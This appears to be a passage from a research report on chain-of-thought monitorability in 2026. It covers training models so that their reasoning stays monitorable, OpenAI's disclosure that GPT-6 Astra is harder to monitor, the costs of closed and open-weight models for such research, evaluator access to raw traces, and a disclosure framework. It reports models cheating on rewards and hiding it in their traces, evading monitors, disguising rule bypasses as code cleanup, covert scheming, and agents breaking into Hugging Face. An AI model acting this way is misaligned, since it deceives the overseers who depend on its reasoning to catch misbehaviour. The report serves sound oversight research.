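Developers can also train for monitorability. Yan and Hewitt had a language model compare high- and low-scoring outputs and infer what the reward actually favoured. They then retrained the original model with a description of this in half of its prompts. The monitor caught 85% of cheating, up from 18%, as the traces now included remarks such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The models still cheated in 79% of runs, so the method mostly made cheating easier to detect. It also caused more false alarms on models trained with a correct reward.

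Anwar and colleagues reward the model for traces that make its output easier to predict, without telling it what a monitor will look for. On the Qwen model that had learned to hide its cheating, they tried the method with and without a limit on how far the model's outputs could change for a given trace:

| Version | Problems on which it cheated | Cheats caught | Other solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
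| Before the new training | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After, without the limit | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After, with the limit | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The version without the limit scores better on g-mean², at about 0.44 against 0.36. But a monitor that flags one honest solution in five would be a nuisance in practice, and the version with the limit solved more than twice as many problems correctly. Comparing them at the same false-alarm rate would be fairer.

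The same researchers found that shorter traces are less informative. When they trained gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly, its average score for legibility and coverage on a set of science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the saving in tokens. A model that reasons briefly costs less for a customer who pays for reasoning by the token, but its trace may be less useful for monitoring.

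These results are encouraging, but they come from models that the researchers had deliberately damaged. Anwar and colleagues say it is not yet established whether the gains extend to natural failures in stronger agents. Only developers can try this on closed models, and outsiders would need the traces to confirm it had worked.

### OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, the day it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls this one of the most important facts about the release. It reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its trace and better able to control what the trace contains.

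According to the system card, most of the decline came from shorter traces, including more that were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared traces of the same length, the gap often closed, but not everywhere. In some tests, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reason in its trace looked unrelated to the change. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing a rule.

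OpenAI also asked models to follow arbitrary rules about how they wrote their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. A model that can change how it writes its reasoning on request might also be able to hide things from a monitor that reads it.

Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to, especially when monitors saw only the trace. A specialised monitor that saw both the trace and the actions caught nearly all the sabotage in the main test, but OpenAI's ordinary monitoring system was less reliable at giving such cases top priority. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text. It also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than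 54,000 coding tasks. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that some of the evidence for better alignment comes from monitoring Astra's traces. If the traces have become less informative, fewer flags are weaker evidence of better behaviour.

The cause of the decline is also disputed. OpenAI attributes it to greater capability, and denies that it trained the traces directly or that Astra's new architecture is responsible. Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique in which a model passes text through some of its layers repeatedly to do more computation before it writes a token. According to the LessWrong commentary, the drop is too large for capability alone to explain. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique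 further.

Customers who pay for Astra's reasoning can check a small part of this:

| OpenAI's finding | What a customer can check |
|---|---|
| Astra reasons more briefly than Sol. | The reasoning token counts for both models on the same tasks |
| Astra more often has an empty or nearly empty trace. | The number of responses with few or no reasoning tokens |
| Astra's actions are easier to monitor. | The detection rate of a monitor that sees only actions, on the customer's own tasks |
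| Astra's traces contain less incriminating evidence. | Nothing direct. A summary may omit the evidence too |
| Astra can control its trace on request. | Nothing reliable, because the summariser may have changed the wording |
| A monitor with full context does worse on Astra. | Nothing |

The first two checks are cheap. If both models averaged 2,000 reasoning tokens per task, the reasoning for 500 tasks would cost $50 on Astra and $20 on Sol at September prices. The results could support OpenAI's main explanation for the decline, but they couldn't show that the decline happened, because a short trace can still contain the one sentence a monitor needs.

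The UK AI Security Institute, an outside body, tested Astra before its release and found that it could solve much harder mathematics problems without a reasoning trace than earlier GPT models could. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. It also couldn't complete its tests of how well monitors work on Astra as an agent. According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, OpenAI doesn't offer the public a mode in which Astra answers without reasoning, so customers can't repeat even the mathematics test.

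## Choosing between closed and open-weight models on a fixed budget

With $2,000, a researcher could ask Claude Opus 5.5 about 22,900 exam questions and read its answers and summaries of its reasoning. The same money would buy about 762,000 calls to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, with a raw reasoning trace for each. Hardly any study needs that many calls, so for short questions the main choice is between a frontier model and one whose reasoning is readable.

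### Hosted and self-run models

Researchers can pay a hosting company by the token to use an open-weight model, much as they would pay the developer of a closed model, or they can download the weights and run the model on hardware they own or rent.

Hosts compete on price because any of them can run the same weights. As of 27 November 2026, OpenRouter's *OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b* listed 20 hosts for the model, which OpenAI released in 2025. They charged $0.03 to $0.35 per million input tokens and $0.15 to $0.95 per million output tokens. The two cheapest offers were among the slowest, at 11 and 22 tokens per second, while the fastest host ran at 822. Speed can affect a study's results. Young limited each call in the 12-model hint study to 300 seconds, which at 11 tokens per second would cut off every response longer than 3,300 tokens.

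Hosts may also run the same weights differently. Some store them at lower precision to save memory, and some may add a system prompt. Young ran all 12 models through OpenRouter and gives both as reasons why others may not get exactly the same results. Unless the customer names a host, OpenRouter picks one for each request and switches to another if that host fails, so a single study could mix results from several hosts. Researchers should use one host throughout and record which one it was.

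A developer's own service can change during a study too. In September 2026 DeepSeek told customers that it would soon answer requests for its larger V4 Pro model with V4.1 Flash (TechNode, *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash*, 2026). DeepSeek later backed away from this plan, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), but on 17 October it updated V4.1 Flash. A study that used V4.1 Flash through DeepSeek's service before and after that date may have tested two versions.

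Hosted prices can also rise. In June, DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for an earlier version of V4 Pro. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* of 8 September listed V4 Pro at $1.98, or $3.96 at peak hours. The 17,500-call hint study would have cost $68 in June and between $152 and $305 in September.

Researchers who run the model themselves pay for computing time. gpt-oss-120b fits on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, and gpt-oss-20b needs 16 GB. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* estimates that the larger model costs $0.12 to $0.44 per million tokens on Nvidia's H100 chip, depending on how fast each user receives text, and $0.03 to $0.08 on the newer B200. These estimates assume that the chip is always busy and use the hourly cost to a large company that owns its chips, which is $1.17 for an H100.

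At the lowest H100 figure, one chip would process the study's 80.5 million tokens in a little over eight hours, for about $10. The true cost could be up to twice that, because SemiAnalysis assumed equal amounts of input and output, and this study is nearly all output, which takes longer. Idle time matters more, because a researcher who keeps the chip for a week of setting up, debugging and rerunning pays for all 168 hours, or $197 even at the owner's cost. For a single study of this kind, a host is usually cheaper.

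Most groups cannot afford to run the largest open-weight models. The weights of V4 Pro take up 893 GB (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*), so running the model requires at least twelve 80 GB chips.

Running a model yourself is worth the trouble when a study needs more than the model's text. Li and colleagues altered DeepSeek-14B's activations along a direction associated with identifying a security flaw, which an ordinary text API doesn't allow. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they altered the activations along random directions. Editing a reasoning trace may be possible on a hosted model, since DeepSeek lists a beta feature for continuing a reply that the customer has begun. A pilot should confirm that the feature accepts altered reasoning.

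### The 17,500-call study on open-weight models

The table uses the token counts from the original example, with 4,000 reasoning tokens per call, and again assumes that the hint changes 15% of the 15,000 hinted answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak, and twice as much during peak hours.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | gpt-oss-120b |
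|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of price | November 2026 | 13 November 2026 | 19 October 2026 | 27 November 2026 |
| Cost of 17,500 calls | $3,052 | $1,526 | $46 off-peak, $92 at peak | $11 to $72, depending on the host |
| Output the researcher can read | 5.25 million tokens, plus summaries | 5.25 million tokens, plus summaries | 75.25 million tokens | 75.25 million tokens |
| Hidden share | 92% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
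| Usable observations about answers | 2,250 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| Usable observations about raw traces | 0 | 0 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| Cost per usable observation about answers | $1.36 | $0.68 | 2 to 4 cents | 0.5 to 3 cents |

The closed models supply no usable observations about raw traces, apart from the mentions of the hint that happen to survive in their summaries.

Real models switch to the hinted answer at different rates. In Young's study, the average rate ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. At those rates, 15,000 hinted calls would yield about 3,000 usable observations from MiniMax-M2.5 and 6,700 from Qwen3.5-27B. Some calls produce nothing usable; Young's program failed to find an answer in up to 58 of a model's 498 plain responses.

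Trace lengths vary even more. The median trace in the same study was 951 tokens for gpt-oss-120b and 3,818 for OLMo-3-7B. If gpt-oss-120b averaged 951 tokens in the hint study, the study would cost about $14 at a host charging $0.15 and $0.60, although the average is probably higher than the median.

With token bills this small, most of the money goes on reading the traces. A person needs about 12 minutes to read a trace of 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. Reading all 2,250 would take 450 hours and cost $22,500 at the salary assumed earlier, $2,000 a week. A language model could judge them all for about $11 at the rate Young paid, half a cent per trace, and a person could check 200 of its judgements in a week.

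In agent studies, the saving on tokens is large enough to change what a researcher can afford. The 20-request task that costs 91 cents on Claude Opus 5.5 with caching would cost about 2.6 cents on V4.1 Flash off-peak, so 17,500 tasks would cost about $450 instead of $15,953. But agent tasks are also where a weaker model is most likely to fail before it does anything worth studying. According to OpenRouter, gpt-oss-120b scores 78.2% on the GPQA Diamond science questions but 0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks.

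### The raw traces of gpt-oss

OpenAI hides the traces of its closed models, but on 5 August 2025 it released two models whose traces anyone can read. OpenAI argued in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) that traces can help detect misbehaviour as long as nobody has directly trained them to look aligned. It said it had not directly supervised either model's traces, and hoped researchers would use the models to build their own monitoring systems.

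OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes the raw reasoning traces as meant for analysis and safety research, and tells developers not to show them to end users because they may contain harmful content or reveal confidential instructions. OpenAI has much the same worries about its closed models, but with gpt-oss it let researchers have the traces and left developers to keep them from the public.

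In one of OpenAI's examples of an unsupervised trace, the model had instructions never to say "5" in any form, and a user asked what "chive" becomes if "f" replaces "ch". In the trace, the model worked out that the word was "five" and discussed how to avoid saying it. Its answer described a number just under six. OpenAI said that the model follows such instructions reliably in its output but often disobeys them in its trace.

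OpenAI published a handful of raw o1 traces in 2024, but the gpt-oss release was the first time outsiders could see raw traces from an OpenAI reasoning model for prompts they chose. Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, a newsletter article, called the release the first sight of any such trace, which overlooks the o1 examples.

Researchers have since used gpt-oss for work they couldn't do with OpenAI's closed models. Yan and Hewitt retrained both versions, Anwar and colleagues retrained the larger one, and Fernandes and colleagues showed people the smaller version's full reasoning traces.

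Young's results for gpt-oss-120b show how much an outsider would have missed if OpenAI had hidden its traces. When a hint changed the model's answer, a keyword search found the hint mentioned in 93% of the traces and none of the answers. But when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given before, Young's judge found that only 16.7% of the traces acknowledged it.

The style of these traces also limits what a study can conclude from them. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested how useful the traces of 12 open-weight models are to a weaker reader. Small language models were shown longer and longer portions of each trace, and the study recorded how often they then reached the right answer. gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate of the 12, at 81%, but its concise traces ranked 11th on this measure. Kimi K2 Thinking, whose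 traces are much longer, ranked first. If a cheap monitor does badly on gpt-oss, the cause may be the terse traces rather than concealed reasoning.

### Do the results carry over to closed models?

The best argument for using open-weight models as stand-ins for closed ones is that developers train both in similar ways. OpenAI says that after gpt-oss's initial training, it used a process similar to the one for o4-mini, including a large amount of reinforcement learning. So gpt-oss's traces are probably the nearest thing an outsider can get to the raw traces of a closed OpenAI model from 2025.

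OpenAI claimed that gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models, nearly matched o4-mini on core reasoning tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how far open-weight models trail closed ones, partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o4-mini scores 146.9, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The older o3-mini is closer, at 141.6. Even so, gpt-oss-120b isn't a copy of o4-mini. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions large-scale distillation, so some of the habits in its traces may come from the model it learned to imitate.

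Some findings also recur across model families. All 12 models in Young's study mentioned hints more often in their traces than in their answers, by 19 to 95 percentage points. All of them also sometimes followed a hint without acknowledging it in the trace, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did when Anthropic tested it. A new closed model would very likely do the same at times.

The 12 models' acknowledgement rates average 69%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. If a closed model belonged to the same group, a standard 95% prediction interval for its rate would run from about 36% to 100%. That range is too wide to be of much use, and a closed frontier model may not belong to the group.

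In Young's data, the number of parameters a model uses per token explains only about 7% of the variation in acknowledgement rates. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B are the same size, yet their rates are 56% and 81%. This should reassure someone who worries that open-weight models are too small to be informative, at least within the range Young tested. But the differences must then come largely from training, and outsiders know very little about how developers train closed models.

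More capable models may also write less helpful traces. Roytburg and colleagues found that, among 12 models, those with higher accuracy tended to have traces that helped a weak reader less. The correlation was −0.39 and hardly changed when they allowed for length. If this trend continues up to the frontier, results from open-weight models will make monitoring frontier models look easier than it is, but a moderate correlation among so few models is weak evidence that it does.

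The best open-weight models are fairly close to closed ones in capability. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January. Later that year, it found larger gaps on two narrower subjects: about seven months on reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months on cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post comparing public and private benchmarks, argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that third-party hosts may have degraded the open models in the private tests, which would exaggerate the gap measured there.

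gpt-oss-120b is easy to run, but it lags behind closed models by much more than four months. In Epoch AI's May data, gpt-oss-120b was 17 points behind GPT-5.5, while Kimi K2.6, another open-weight model, was less than 7 points behind.

Even four months can matter a great deal for research on reasoning traces. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. GPT-5.5 hardly ever followed OpenAI's arbitrary rules about how to write its reasoning, whereas Astra usually did. A researcher who studied a model at GPT-5.5's level that summer would reasonably have concluded that models can barely control their traces, but by September that was wrong. The two models also differ in architecture, so an open-weight model that matches Astra's scores might still reason differently.

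General findings from open-weight models carry over to closed models better than measurements do. An open-weight study can show that a monitor or a training method can fail in a particular way, which is a reason to look for the same failure in closed models, but it can't show how often the failure occurs in any of them.

### Have billing and concealment changed what researchers study?

The table lists eight studies of faithfulness or monitorability from 2026, as of 27 November. They are a convenience sample rather than the result of a systematic search. For the last four, the choice of model follows from what the method requires.

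| Study | Models whose traces it examined | Reason for using them |
|---|---|---|
| Young, *Lie to Me* | 12 open-weight models | Earlier studies had covered very few of them |
| Roytburg and colleagues | 12 open-weight models | Closed models' APIs return only summaries |
| Hao and colleagues | 3 open-weight models | Closed models' reasoning isn't publicly accessible |
| Li and colleagues | 3 open-weight models | Access to activations and raw traces |
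| Yan and Hewitt | Two gpt-oss models and Nemotron 3 Nano | Retraining the models |
| Anwar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-120b | Retraining the models |
| Bürger and colleagues | Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 models | Cutting traces short and forcing an answer |
| Carlon and colleagues | Open-weight models, including Qwen3-14B | Readable traces |

All eight studies used open-weight models, but a study that reads raw traces has almost no other option without a developer's help. This sample cannot show that billing or hidden traces caused any researchers to change their plans. Several would have needed the weights anyway, and the sample excludes any studies abandoned because the traces were hidden.

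Two of the papers cite hidden reasoning traces as the reason they excluded closed models. Roytburg and colleagues omitted GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because setting a raw trace against a summary would be an "apples-to-oranges comparison". Hao and colleagues gave a similar reason. In early 2025, Anthropic's customers could read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's full reasoning, so a comparison like Roytburg's could have included a Claude model then.

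There is less evidence that price affects the choice. Young, Roytburg and colleagues, and Li and colleagues don't mention price when they explain their choice of models. Price wouldn't have been much of an obstacle for Young either. Each model in that study needed 3,486 calls, which would cost about $304 on Claude Opus 5.5 at the example's token counts. Price is more likely to influence long agent studies and researchers without grants, but a survey of published papers would miss any studies that were never started because of price.

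A better test would compare outside studies from before and after May 2025, when Anthropic began replacing reasoning traces with summaries. If concealment mattered, Claude models should have disappeared from studies of traces after that date but not from studies of behaviour. Even this pattern would not be conclusive, because open-weight models were improving quickly at the time and may have attracted researchers for that reason alone.

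### Choosing by research question

The claim a study wants to make should settle which model it uses:

| Question | Model to use |
|---|---|
| Does the newest model cheat or exceed its permissions on long tasks? | The closed model, with its actions as the evidence |
| Could a company that receives only summaries catch this? | The closed model that the company uses |
| Does the trace acknowledge a hint, and does editing the trace change the answer? | At least two open-weight models from different families |
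| Does a training method make traces less informative? | An open-weight model small enough to retrain |
| When a frontier model cheats, could reading traces help explain or catch it? | A closed model and open-weight models on the same tasks |
| Does one closed model reason more faithfully than another? | Neither kind. This needs the closed models' raw traces |

A paired design, in which closed and open-weight models get the same prompts and scoring, costs little more than a closed-model study. The hint study would cost $763 on Claude Opus 5.5 in batches, $46 on V4.1 Flash and $46 on gpt-oss-120b at a mid-priced host. A language model could judge the 4,500 switched traces for about $22. That would leave $1,123 of a $2,000 budget to pay a person to read about 110 of those traces in full. For an agent study, 1,200 runs of the 20-request task would cost about $1,094 on Opus and $31 on V4.1 Flash.

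The researcher has to report the closed and open-weight results separately. Young's data suggest that the relationship between answers and traces varies too much between models to be worked out on open-weight models and then used to estimate a closed model's traces from its answers. By keyword search, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces but none of its answers, while Seed-1.6-Flash mentioned it in only 60% of its traces but 30% of its answers. A closed model whose answers never mention the hint could resemble either model or neither.

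Pairing a closed model with open-weight ones is most useful for checking whether the open-weight traces are relevant to the closed model. If the same hints or loopholes sway both to a similar degree, the open-weight traces at least concern the same behaviour, and a monitor that fails on them is worth testing on the closed model. If only the closed model shows the behaviour, the open-weight traces can't explain it, and the researcher needs the closed model's traces.

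## Getting raw traces, research credits or disclosures from developers

A developer can help an outside researcher in three ways. Research credits lower the price of a study but leave the reasoning hidden. Trace access lets selected people read the reasoning. Disclosures give everyone the developer's own measurements of its traces, but not the traces. Researchers should decide which they need before they apply.

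### Research credits

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer outside researchers about $1,000 in API credits. OpenAI funds work on safety, misuse and the social effects of AI, and reviews applications in March, June, September and December. Applicants must currently be affiliated with a university or another research organisation, or belong to a nonprofit that does research. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* puts the wait after each review at four to six weeks, so someone who just misses the December review may not receive credits until April or May. The credits expire after a year, and researchers who move to another university can't take them along.

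Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes a narrower programme, for safety and alignment topics the company considers high priority. Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month and normally awards $1,000, with more in rare cases. It sometimes gets thousands of applications in a week and doesn't reply to those it rejects. Researchers who want credits for Gemini should ask Google what it currently offers and budget for the full price until they have an answer.

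The cost formula converts an award into calls. With the token counts from the hint study (300 input, 4,000 reasoning and 300 visible), $1,000 buys:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one call | $0.1744 | $0.0872 |
| Calls | 5,733 | 11,467 |
| Usable observations, if 15% of hinted answers switch | 737 | 1,474 |
| Calls if the researcher uses batches | 11,467 | 22,935 |
| Part of the award that pays for hidden reasoning | $917 | $917 |

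An Anthropic award would therefore cover the whole 17,500-call study if it were run in batches, with $237 left for a pilot, while an OpenAI award would cover about two-thirds of it. In agent studies, $1,000 would pay for only about 1,100 of the 20-request tasks on Opus, or 250 tasks at the $4.00 per task that Artificial Analysis spent.

OpenAI also has a much larger programme, separate from its research credits, that gives academics free access to ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that the offer runs through 2027 and includes GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. ChatGPT can help write code or check a proof, but a controlled experiment needs the API, where the researcher can fix the settings and log the token counts.

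Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's research credit programme offers raw traces. OpenAI's credits apply to its publicly available models and Anthropic's to its standard models, so recipients will probably get the same summaries as paying customers.

Recipients don't get permission to extract the hidden reasoning either. They must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, and OpenAI tells researchers to appeal if they think their work got them banned. Joining Anthropic's programme doesn't exempt recipients from Anthropic's policy, and the company acts against any organisation whose prompts break the rules too often. Its models may also refuse to repeat their reasoning, as described earlier. Anthropic can exempt people who already collaborate closely with one of its employees, so a researcher who plans to test extraction should get written permission before the first call. Nobody outside the developer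 can verify that text extracted from a closed model is the real trace.

### Outsiders who have read raw traces

A few organisations have read raw traces with a developer's consent. METR read GPT-5's traces when it evaluated the model in the weeks before its release in August 2025, on the condition that OpenAI approve the report. When the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research, it had the full chain of thought for Anthropic's models but not for GPT-5 (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Even a government institute can therefore end up comparing models on unequal evidence.

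Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on a study that depended on reasoning traces. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the two organisations looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI cautioned that the models may have behaved better because they recognised the tests, and that the results rely on being able to read and trust the traces.

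Davies and Bearman (2026) point out in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that the researchers also noticed frontier models departing from standard English in their traces. A customer would probably have missed this, because a summariser can turn odd language into ordinary prose.

Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided whether METR could publish the non-public evidence it wanted to include. METR could compare four competitors that don't have this access to each other's models, but readers of the public report can't know what the companies held back.

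METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how little time an outsider may get. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR examined the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit first spent two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total.

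Three people working eight-hour days could read about 720 traces in six days, at the 12 minutes per trace estimated earlier. The team had far more material than it could read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. It described their judgement as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Anyone negotiating trace access should therefore ask for enough time to check a sample by hand.

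### What the embedded evaluators will see

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI too, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The first agreements followed in October and November:

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Main limits |
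|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training data, intermediate versions of models, and reinforcement learning runs | Agreed models, periods and questions, over four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Records of training and evaluation attempts, and of what the monitors flagged | One large reinforcement learning run |
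| Transluce at OpenAI | Tests of alignment after training, and their results | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |

Apollo will see at least some reasoning traces. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes access to training runs "with available reasoning traces and rewards". One of the four claims Apollo will assess is about monitorability, namely that the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards would be detectable.

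METR will probably see traces at both companies. The records it gets from OpenAI would normally include the model's reasoning, and Anthropic's list of excluded material doesn't include traces. But the ban on customer data presumably covers traces from customers' conversations, so METR may have to rely on traces from tests and from Anthropic's internal use of Claude.

Anthropic's publication terms are better. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public without revealing the redacted text. Only METR has both these terms and employee-like access. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need approval to publish.

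Apollo will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that let OpenAI redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something, which is useful because readers need to know that evidence is missing before they can discount a conclusion.

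Critics point out that this is much less than an employee gets. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may talk to, and, according to Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale, no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied to WXPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

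By December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had accused OpenAI of treating part of one model's training as the entire scope of the assessment, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the planned access, that evaluators already had transcripts and monitors from the company's largest training run, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't judge who is right. But if Apollo sees only part of one model's training, it can't establish that subversion would be detectable in OpenAI's models generally.

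Informal help from employees has become risky too. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers it suspected of leaking details of its model designs to an outside researcher, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, led the paper that made the best-known case for reading traces. OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, but they dispute its account. Either way, an outsider who wants to discuss traces with a developer's staff should insist on a written agreement that covers the conversation.

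### What the rules require

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. This doesn't give every researcher a right to raw traces, because a researcher must first qualify as an evaluator and what counts as adequate depends on the case. For a minor update to an existing model, adequate access could mean little more than ordinary use of the API.

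Starting in January 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits. An auditor might need traces to check a developer's claims about monitoring, but the developer only has to publish a summary of the audit.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that without deeper access, outsiders may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control, which would undermine the EU code and state laws in California and New York. Apollo stands to gain from wider access, but its argument is sound where a safety claim depends on the reasoning trace. If a developer argues that its model is safe because a monitor would catch plotting in the model's reasoning, an evaluator who sees only outputs can't test that claim.

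### The five-condition disclosure framework

Disclosures could reach everyone whom these arrangements leave out. Davies and Bearman propose that developers report a fixed set of indicators with each new model. They argue that monitoring a model through its traces works only if five conditions hold, and they choose an indicator for each:

| Condition | What the developer would provide | What an outsider would learn |
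|---|---|---|
| The trace exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning. | Raw traces for qualified third parties, with relevant details of the model's architecture | Whether the model still reasons in text, and whether it can do complex reasoning elsewhere |
| People can read the trace. | An average legibility score from 0 to 4, from a language model calibrated against human ratings | Whether the traces are drifting away from ordinary language |
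| The trace is faithful. | Scores on several kinds of test, before and after the later stages of training | Whether traces omit influences, do no real work or carry hidden content, and whether training made this worse |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour. | The share of harmful behaviours that evade the monitor | How much the developer's own monitoring would miss |
| The trace improves on monitoring actions alone. | Detection rates with actions only, the trace only, and both | How much a study of actions alone is likely to miss |

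The indicators for faithfulness include the hint and intervention tests described earlier, as well as paraphrasing tests, in which researchers reword a trace without changing its apparent meaning and check whether the model's performance drops. A drop suggests that the exact wording carried information that an ordinary reader can't see.

The last indicator, which Davies and Bearman call uplift, is the figure that customers couldn't compute in the monitoring example. If the developer reported it, a researcher could add it to the detection rate of a monitor that sees only actions, and so roughly estimate what a monitor that also sees the trace would catch. The estimate is reasonable only if the developer used similar tasks and the same false alarm rate, so the report should describe the tasks and state the rate.

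Davies and Bearman chose from 21 candidate indicators, scoring each out of five for how informative it is, how ready the method is, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily developers can report it and how likely they are to agree to do so. Access to traces had the highest total, 22 out of 25, partly because outsiders need it to check everything else. Uplift scored only two for verifiability, so a customer who can't calculate it can't check the developer's figure either.

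Developers wouldn't have to report whether they had trained a model's traces against a monitor. This omission matters a great deal for safety research because in Baker and colleagues' experiment, such training taught the model to hide its cheating. The paper rates this disclosure as highly informative but leaves it out because outsiders couldn't verify the answer and developers would consider it too sensitive. An unverifiable answer would still be worth having, since a company that publicly denies such training takes a risk if the denial is false, and an embedded evaluator could check it later.

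Davies and Bearman audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as of mid-October 2026. All three had fully disclosed uplift and only partly disclosed each of the other four indicators. They infer that reporting the full set is feasible, since each indicator has been reported by at least one developer. The audit supports this less than it seems to, because a developer could earn a partial mark by testing a single domain. Even on uplift, the three companies used different tasks and metrics, so their figures aren't comparable.

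The framework doesn't solve that problem, because it leaves the choice of tests to developers. This makes the indicators harder to game, since there is no single benchmark to train for, but it also lets a developer pick the test on which its model does best. A reasonable compromise would be to publish one common test alongside the developer's own, and to have an outside body regularly replace the common test's questions.

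Disclosure also doesn't oblige anyone to act. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, drew a lot of criticism, and released the model anyway. Without the disclosure, customers would not have known about the decline. Greenblatt and colleagues, whose proposal Davies and Bearman discuss, want developers to report an earlier warning sign, the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. Outsiders would verify the figure, which could show, before monitoring starts to fail, that a new design relies less on its trace.

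### Reading rooms and delayed samples

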